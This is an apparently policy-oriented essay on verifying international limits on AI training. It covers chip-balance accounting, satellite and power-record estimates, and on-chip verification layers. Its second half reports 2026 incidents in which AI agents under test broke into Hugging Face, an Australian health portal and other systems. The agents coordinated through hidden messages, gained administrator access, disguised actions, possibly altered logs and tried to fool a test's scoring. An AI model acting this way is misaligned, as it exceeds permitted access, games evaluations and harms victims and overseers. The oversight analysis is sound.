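The speed is correct for 16-bit calculations. Most leading developers probably train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, so they would need only about 16,000 chips. The higher achieved speed that Scher and colleagues assumed would reduce this to about 13,000, and newer chips would reduce it further.

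The 45-megawatt figure may be slightly low. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice its chips' rated power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's more detailed allowances for servers and cooling raise this to 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip, or 47 to 55 megawatts in total. A 45-megawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as 35,000 American homes and would cost about $1.4 billion to build and equip.

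The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026. On the same assumptions, it could finish the run in under five days, or in 90 days using a twentieth of its capacity. A 90-day run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 320 chips and half a megawatt.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip counts explains how to estimate the number of chips sold from that revenue, by working out how much came from each type and dividing by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave totals that can be compared with these estimates. He said the company had sold 4 million chips outside China from the generation that includes the H100, and Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million. For the next generation,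 Blackwell, he said 3 million and the model gave about 2.5 million.

Epoch AI did not try to fully resolve the Blackwell difference, which is reasonable for a group tracking industry trends. The difference would matter more to an inspector, because the missing chips would be enough for at least 14 runs like the one in the example.

Other companies disclose less. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's chips, and for Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, it relies on analysts' estimates. For most types of chip, the upper end of Epoch AI's range is about twice the lower end. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese AI computing as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque. Their charts use Epoch AI's data, so they are not an independent measurement. The CFC-11 finding was more secure because NOAA and AGAGE had each collected their own air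 samples.

### The chip balance

Scientists calculated CFC-11 emissions from the change in the atmospheric stock and the amount destroyed. A similar balance for chips would be:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips accounted for − chips retired

Chips differ in power, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. A million of Google's latest chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of those were running at that point.

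Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but few would have worn out by the end of 2025, because its count begins in 2022 and AI chips probably last three to six years. In the year from February 2022, Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from AI computing, mostly from an older chip, the A100, that cost around $12,000. At that price, the revenue equals about 900,000 chips, each with a third of an H100's power. Scrapping them all would remove only about 0.3 million H100-equivalents.

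The number of chips that outsiders can locate is the hardest figure to establish. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database estimates that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's installed AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The table applies those shares to the chips running at the end of 2025. The results are only illustrative, because the two dates are about a year apart and the number of chips has grown a great deal since the end of 2025.

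| Millions of H100-equivalents | 79 per cent located | 46 per cent located | 30 per cent located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made and sold | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Accounted for: being installed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Accounted for: at known data centres | 12.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Retired, at most | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unaccounted for | 3.1 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| Example runs those chips could do at once | About 100 | About 260 | About 340 |

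Most of the unaccounted-for chips are probably being used for ordinary work in places nobody has mapped. Outsiders know much more about who owns chips than about where they are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing to five American companies, but an inspector cannot work out from a company's total which buildings to visit.

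The balance is also sensitive to small mistakes. If installation takes six months instead of three, the estimate of chips still being installed rises from 4 million to 8 million H100-equivalents. In April 2026, nine days after launching its ownership data, Epoch AI found it had counted some of the cloud company Oracle's chips twice, according to its *Changelog*. The error was about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the total.

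The example run would use 0.2 per cent of the chips running at the end of 2025, while the estimate of unaccounted-for chips ranges from 3 to 11 million. Atmospheric scientists could be more certain of the rise in CFC-11 emissions than of the total. Inspectors could not rely on changes in the chip balance in the same way, because a training run does not change the number of chips.

### Chips that went missing after sale

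The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling tests how well outsiders can follow chips after a sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and would be enough for 20 example runs, with a range of 9 to 50.

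Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000, and assumed that these were between 10 and 80 per cent of the total. Its middle estimate was 25 per cent, and it based these rates partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 375,000 at the highest rate and 3 million at the lowest. After discounting doubtful allegations, Epoch AI arrived at about 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by their likely sales, and gave about 700,000.

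Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged chips, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Other estimates are similar but not independent of each other. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure.

One of the two large cases shows a chip balance working for a single company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not show where the other 50,000 went, or that anyone broke the law. The comparison was possible because the total was known and Nvidia's staff could enter the buildings and count the chips. Outsiders don't know the total for the whole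 world, and they can't enter every building to count.

Customs records provide another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though customs figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when two countries classify the same goods differently. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit, traced restricted chips through company ownership and university purchases, and found in September 2026 that they were still reaching China.

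Estimates of China's total AI computing depend on what they include. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14 per cent. The difference between the low and high ends of its range, 1.8 and 4.8 million, is equivalent to more than 90 example runs. An AI body would have to decide which country should report a run on rented chips before it could say that a report was missing.

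### Data centres from above

Epoch AI finds data centres through news, company announcements and local permits, and sometimes by searching satellite images of a whole county. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electricity substation.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much computing a site can support. Analysts count the units and the fans on each, and estimate how much heat they can remove:

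power for computing = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ allowance for other heat

They then divide by the power each chip needs. If they don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

The results can be very accurate. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. It expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80 per cent of the time. For a site as large as Colossus 2, that would still leave a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts, a spread 14 times the size of the example run. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled equipment for cooling towers and first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic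 for the building.

Outsiders' coverage of AI computing capacity is improving quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public reports and captured only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's newer database began with 13 American sites and by September 2026 covered 86 sites and 44 per cent of capacity (*AI data centers*).

Epoch AI says its database misses many sites below 100 megawatts, and the example run would fit in a site less than half that size. The database also covers mostly American sites and leaves out most that opened before 2024. Permits are often not online, especially outside the United States. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. On paper, that is enough to complete the example run in about two months.

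Few other outsiders publish such work. SemiAnalysis, a research company, has a model based on satellite images but sells it to businesses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Government intelligence agencies can presumably see more, but they choose what to release.

### Electricity records

Power companies and grid operators know how much electricity a large customer uses, but outsiders usually see only what appears in public filings. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists each generator's capacity. Some grid operators announce large new connections. Analysts also use thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running.

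Several such records together can narrow an estimate. Epoch AI found six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most reliable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total capacity over time measured in power, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

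Electricity use is weak evidence of a training run at a site nobody already suspects. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, so 45 megawatts is less than 1 per cent of that, and many ordinary factories use as much. A grid operator could tell that a customer used a lot of power but would need other information to know that it was training a model.

### Why seeing a data centre is not enough

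Companies use the same chips to experiment, to train models and to run finished models for customers, and the building, cooling and power line look the same from outside in each case. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it split its computing that year about evenly between research and serving users. The example run would have occupied less than 2 per cent of its chips. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments rather than the final training of its models, so even a breakdown of research and customer use would not reveal a single large run.

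Outsiders often don't know which company is using a data center, because developers rent computing from cloud companies under secret contracts. The five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers and to other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared, describes a "large leap" from locating a data centre to learning what it does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a rule that might avoid this difficulty by limiting the speed of the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so a data centre with slow connections could run finished models but not train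 large new ones. The paper considers this promising and probably feasible with existing technology, but lists many drawbacks.

### Why FLOP is becoming a weaker measure

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that is right, a developer could match the example run after two years with about 3,600 H100s and 5 megawatts. The chip balance would have to be nine times as accurate to detect it, and a site that small would be much harder to find.

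Developers are also getting better at combining the computing power of chips in different places, so the size of any one site matters less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an agreement may be unable to exempt data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. Monitoring them all would be expensive and intrusive, and many would have nothing to do with advanced AI.

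Training FLOP also excludes the computing a company uses after training, when it can run many copies of the model and spend more computing on each task. FLOP is a poor measure of the capacity to run models, because that also depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity measured in operations grew 2.6 times.

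The RAND paper covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It accepts that a powerful model may be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

### Staff and released models

Employees can know things that satellites cannot detect, such as which model a company is training and how much computing it has used. The RAND paper describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, with precedents in other fields. How well these programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An engineer may also not know whether a government has reported a run, since another office or ministry handles the reporting.

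Staff who report a hidden training run face very different risks in different countries. California's law protects employees who report certain dangers, although the paper notes press reports that American companies had suppressed whistleblowers. An employee of a secret state programme would be more like the Soviet biologists who hid their whaling records for decades. The paper discusses how to protect such people from their own governments, but an AI body could not count on anyone coming forward.

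Anyone can test a model that a company has released, and an unexpectedly capable one might raise questions about how its developer trained it. The test would not show how much computation the developer used, because better algorithms could produce the same result with less. Testing released models would also miss those that a company or government uses only internally, and a developer might make a released model behave differently for testers. The RAND paper therefore does not rely on checking public products.

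### Checks inside the data centre

The RAND paper, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. It divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that:

1. developers produced their declared models in the way they say;
2. those models meet the agreed rules;
3. known data centres have no unexplained computing; and
4. nobody has a hidden data centre or a large hidden collection of chips.

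A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever task inspectors did worst. Satellite images and chip counts help with the fourth task, but the first three depend largely on information from inside. The paper proposes six largely separate ways, or "layers", of doing all four tasks. The last column of the table is an inference from how each layer would work.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty | Could outsiders use it without the operator's consent? |
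|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems, and buyers may not trust the supplier | No |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware | No |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, while trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a separate secure cluster | No |
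| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many know and how loyal they are | Partly |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully | No |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information by their own means | Other countries cannot easily check it | Yes |

The verification proposal uses satellite images and open-source information only as supplements, because they are less robust than its six layers. Most methods that outsiders can use today are therefore outside its main design. Intelligence agencies can act alone, but the government they accuse can dismiss their claims, and neutral countries may be unable to judge them. In the CFC-11 case, by contrast, NOAA's scientists had published measurements and methods that anyone could check.

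Checks built into chips would give the clearest view of what the chips were doing. A chip could be designed to start only with approved software, which would record traces of the chip's work. The operator would declare what the chips had done, and a protected computer would compare the declaration with the record without revealing the model or data to inspectors. Some chips already have security features that could be used for this, because companies want protection against hackers.

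The first objections concern trust in the chips. The government being checked may be trying to defeat the system with all its resources, so inspectors would need to know that every chip matched its published design. The buyer, in turn, worries that a foreign supplier has built in a way to spy on its work. The paper lists designing secure features and checking finished chips as unsolved research problems.

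A second objection is that if a chip can report on its owner, a government could use it to watch lawful work and steal secrets. Some versions would also stop a chip from doing work that broke the rules, so whoever controlled the approvals could shut down another country's computing. One suggestion is to restrict checks to very large amounts of computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Those safeguards would need an agreement between governments that distrust one another.

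Existing chips without secure features might also need replacing. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so if every new chip had carried the features from the start of 2026, most of the world's capacity would soon have had them. But the 20 million H100-equivalents already sold would still have been enough for more than 600 example runs at once. Network taps and sensors might work with older hardware, but according to the paper, those methods, like the on-chip ones, will probably be easy to get around until researchers have built and tested better versions.

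A country that controls a supply of chips may be able to impose such checks without everyone's consent. The United States could make them a condition of export, and the paper suggests that verifying how buyers use chips could replace some US export bans. American officials would then learn what foreign buyers were computing, but foreign governments would learn nothing about American data centres. The checks would also give China another reason to prefer Huawei's chips, and outsiders already have to rely on analysts' estimates of how many of those there are.

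## Who discovered the AI incidents of 2026?

AI developers found most of the known cases themselves, usually after one victim had gone public. In 2026, several companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing. A victim has its own evidence of an intrusion and a strong reason to look for it, so outsiders should notice these incidents more easily than a hidden training run. Yet only one of the victims described here is known to have noticed before a developer contacted it.

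### Hugging Face and OpenAI each had half the evidence

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. Its staff found the intrusion with software that uses AI to sort security alerts, then reconstructed it from more than 17,000 logged events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company did not know which model was behind the attack and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

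The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's records. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible. It told the public the next day.

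Hugging Face had a detailed record of an attack but did not know who had carried it out, and OpenAI had found misbehaving agents without knowing whom they had attacked. Comparing the two sets of records showed within hours that these agents had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff had seen warnings much earlier, according to the company's incident report, published on 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages on a shared server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took the server offline, tightened the controls and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before agents broke into Hugging Face. The managers responsible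 for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these warnings as signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

OpenAI's first public account was more favourable to the company. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion but wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. According to the August report, the alert concerned OpenAI's systems, and staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. They would probably have made the connection even if Hugging Face had said nothing, because they found the stolen credentials through their own investigation. But the alert that led them to the credentials came six days after the intrusion had ended, and only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI,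 which developed them.

### Old records that nobody had searched

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, staff had identified breaches of three real organisations, the earliest dating from April. Anthropic sent notices to all three on 27 July and published an account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. Anthropic and the contractor that ran the tests had not known that the test machines were connected to the internet.

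In one of the three cases, Claude published a harmful software package on a public registry, and the registry's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run the package, and the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic.

Anthropic had the evidence for about three months before anyone looked for it. Similarly, scientists searched the Gosan and Hateruma records only after the global CFC-11 finding.

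OpenAI found its next major case in the same way. On 18 June one of its agents, which was supposed to research public spending on skin medicines, entered a non-public statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Staff discovered the breach in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face case. They notified the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did.

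Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public in late September about the infiltration of the country's health system and also raised the case at the UN General Assembly, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October and said staff had delayed because they wanted to understand the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

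OpenAI reported a later Australian breach more quickly. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during training tests, which had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that its Gemini models had been involved in breaches in May. This does not establish who noticed the breaches first, because Google could have known about them long before the press did.

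### Counting who noticed first

| Case | Event | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When victims or authorities heard | When the public heard | Time from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The victim | 20 July | The victim told law enforcement by 16 July | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's role | 5 days, and 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| Three Anthropic breaches | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest |
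| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | August | 10 September | Late September | More than 3 months |
| New South Wales government | About late September | OpenAI | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | About a week |
| Google's Gemini breaches | May | Not established | Not established | Not established | September | About 4 months |

Leaving Google aside, the table contains six breaches. Developers found five and a victim found one. No outside investigator or journalist found any of the six. Journalists did bring the Gemini breaches to public attention.

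Four of the five discoveries by developers came from searches that began after the Hugging Face case became public. The Hugging Face staff who published their findings on 16 July therefore contributed to more of the discoveries in the table than are counted as theirs. Without them, Anthropic might have left its April records unread for longer, though OpenAI's own investigation would probably have led to a public disclosure eventually.

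Discovery times also differed. Hugging Face took days, while developers took months to find breaches that only they could identify, except in the New South Wales case, which came after OpenAI had installed better monitoring. Hugging Face's records confirm when the July intrusion ended, but the dates on which OpenAI and Anthropic learned of their incidents come from the companies' own accounts.

### What METR could check

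OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They read about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

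In its first account, in July, OpenAI described agents breaking in to get the answers to their test. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack.

But the investigators depended on OpenAI for nearly all their evidence. They could not retrieve data from its systems themselves and had to ask staff for it. For the first two visits they worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

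The investigators also tried to measure how complete the new set was. They took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. This is a good test of whether OpenAI had left out agents that used the board, but it can't reveal agents that communicated elsewhere, and the messages also came from OpenAI. The company estimated that this board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through the same server. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not examine it closely.

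The agents may also have altered the records. Around 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised, apparently as small experiments. The investigators saw no sign of successful large-scale tampering but could not rule it out. The records were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found several errors in its analysis and expected there were more.

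OpenAI also decided much of what the investigation would cover. It set the period at 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later, which is the period Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives. The agreed questions left out the agents' behaviour in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. The investigators therefore could not say whether OpenAI should have caught the problem earlier. They also had no mandate to check its later claim that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

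OpenAI could remove confidential information from the final report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The investigators admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

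A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR has itself called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those investigators would still start from the company's logs, whereas NOAA's chemists collected their own air samples.

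### Do these disclosures show that self-reporting can work?

There is a good case for relying on companies' own reports. Anthropic disclosed three breaches within a week of starting to look for them, although neither organisation it reached had complained. OpenAI told the Australian government about an intrusion that officials might never have found. OpenAI also reported faster once it had better monitoring and a clearer rule about whom to tell. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure, partly because it would set clear expectations.

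AI developers may also be better placed to report on themselves than a national ozone office is to report on its country's industry. Officials in Beijing had to find illegal CFC-11 plants whose owners were hiding from them, whereas Anthropic already had the transcripts and needed only a reason to search them. Anthropic later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and told the committee it had found none.

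Nobody outside the companies can confirm such a negative result. Companies also had unusually strong reasons to be open in the summer of 2026, when a victim had just exposed one developer and others could expect questions, so their behaviour then is weaker evidence of what they would report in a quiet year. Still, their disclosures went well beyond what Hugging Face had forced into the open, so fear of exposure by victims is unlikely to fully explain their openness.

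OpenAI was still searching in October. It had extended its review back to November 2025 and was spending more than $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of data. Few regulators could afford such a search even with the records, so outside checks of a company's conclusions would probably have to rely on samples.

### Companies are not governments

These were accidents at private companies, and no country had promised in a treaty to prevent or report them. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia seems to have come from caution and poor procedure, whereas a government hiding a training run would be trying to avoid discovery and could order staff to keep quiet and classify the logs. Governments might also react differently to the same facts if the developer were foreign. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that it "would be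 an international crisis" if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face.

A breach of an outside system also has a victim, who can publish logs without the developer's permission. An undeclared training run may affect nobody outside the data centre, in which case there would be no victim like Hugging Face to publish logs.

Six breaches are also too few to support percentages, and they are not a random sample, because they exclude any that both the developer and the victim missed. The cases the companies have published are easier to find than others would be, because the agents left long written records. A developer that kept poorer records, or never searched them, would have fewer breaches to disclose and would look safer than Anthropic.
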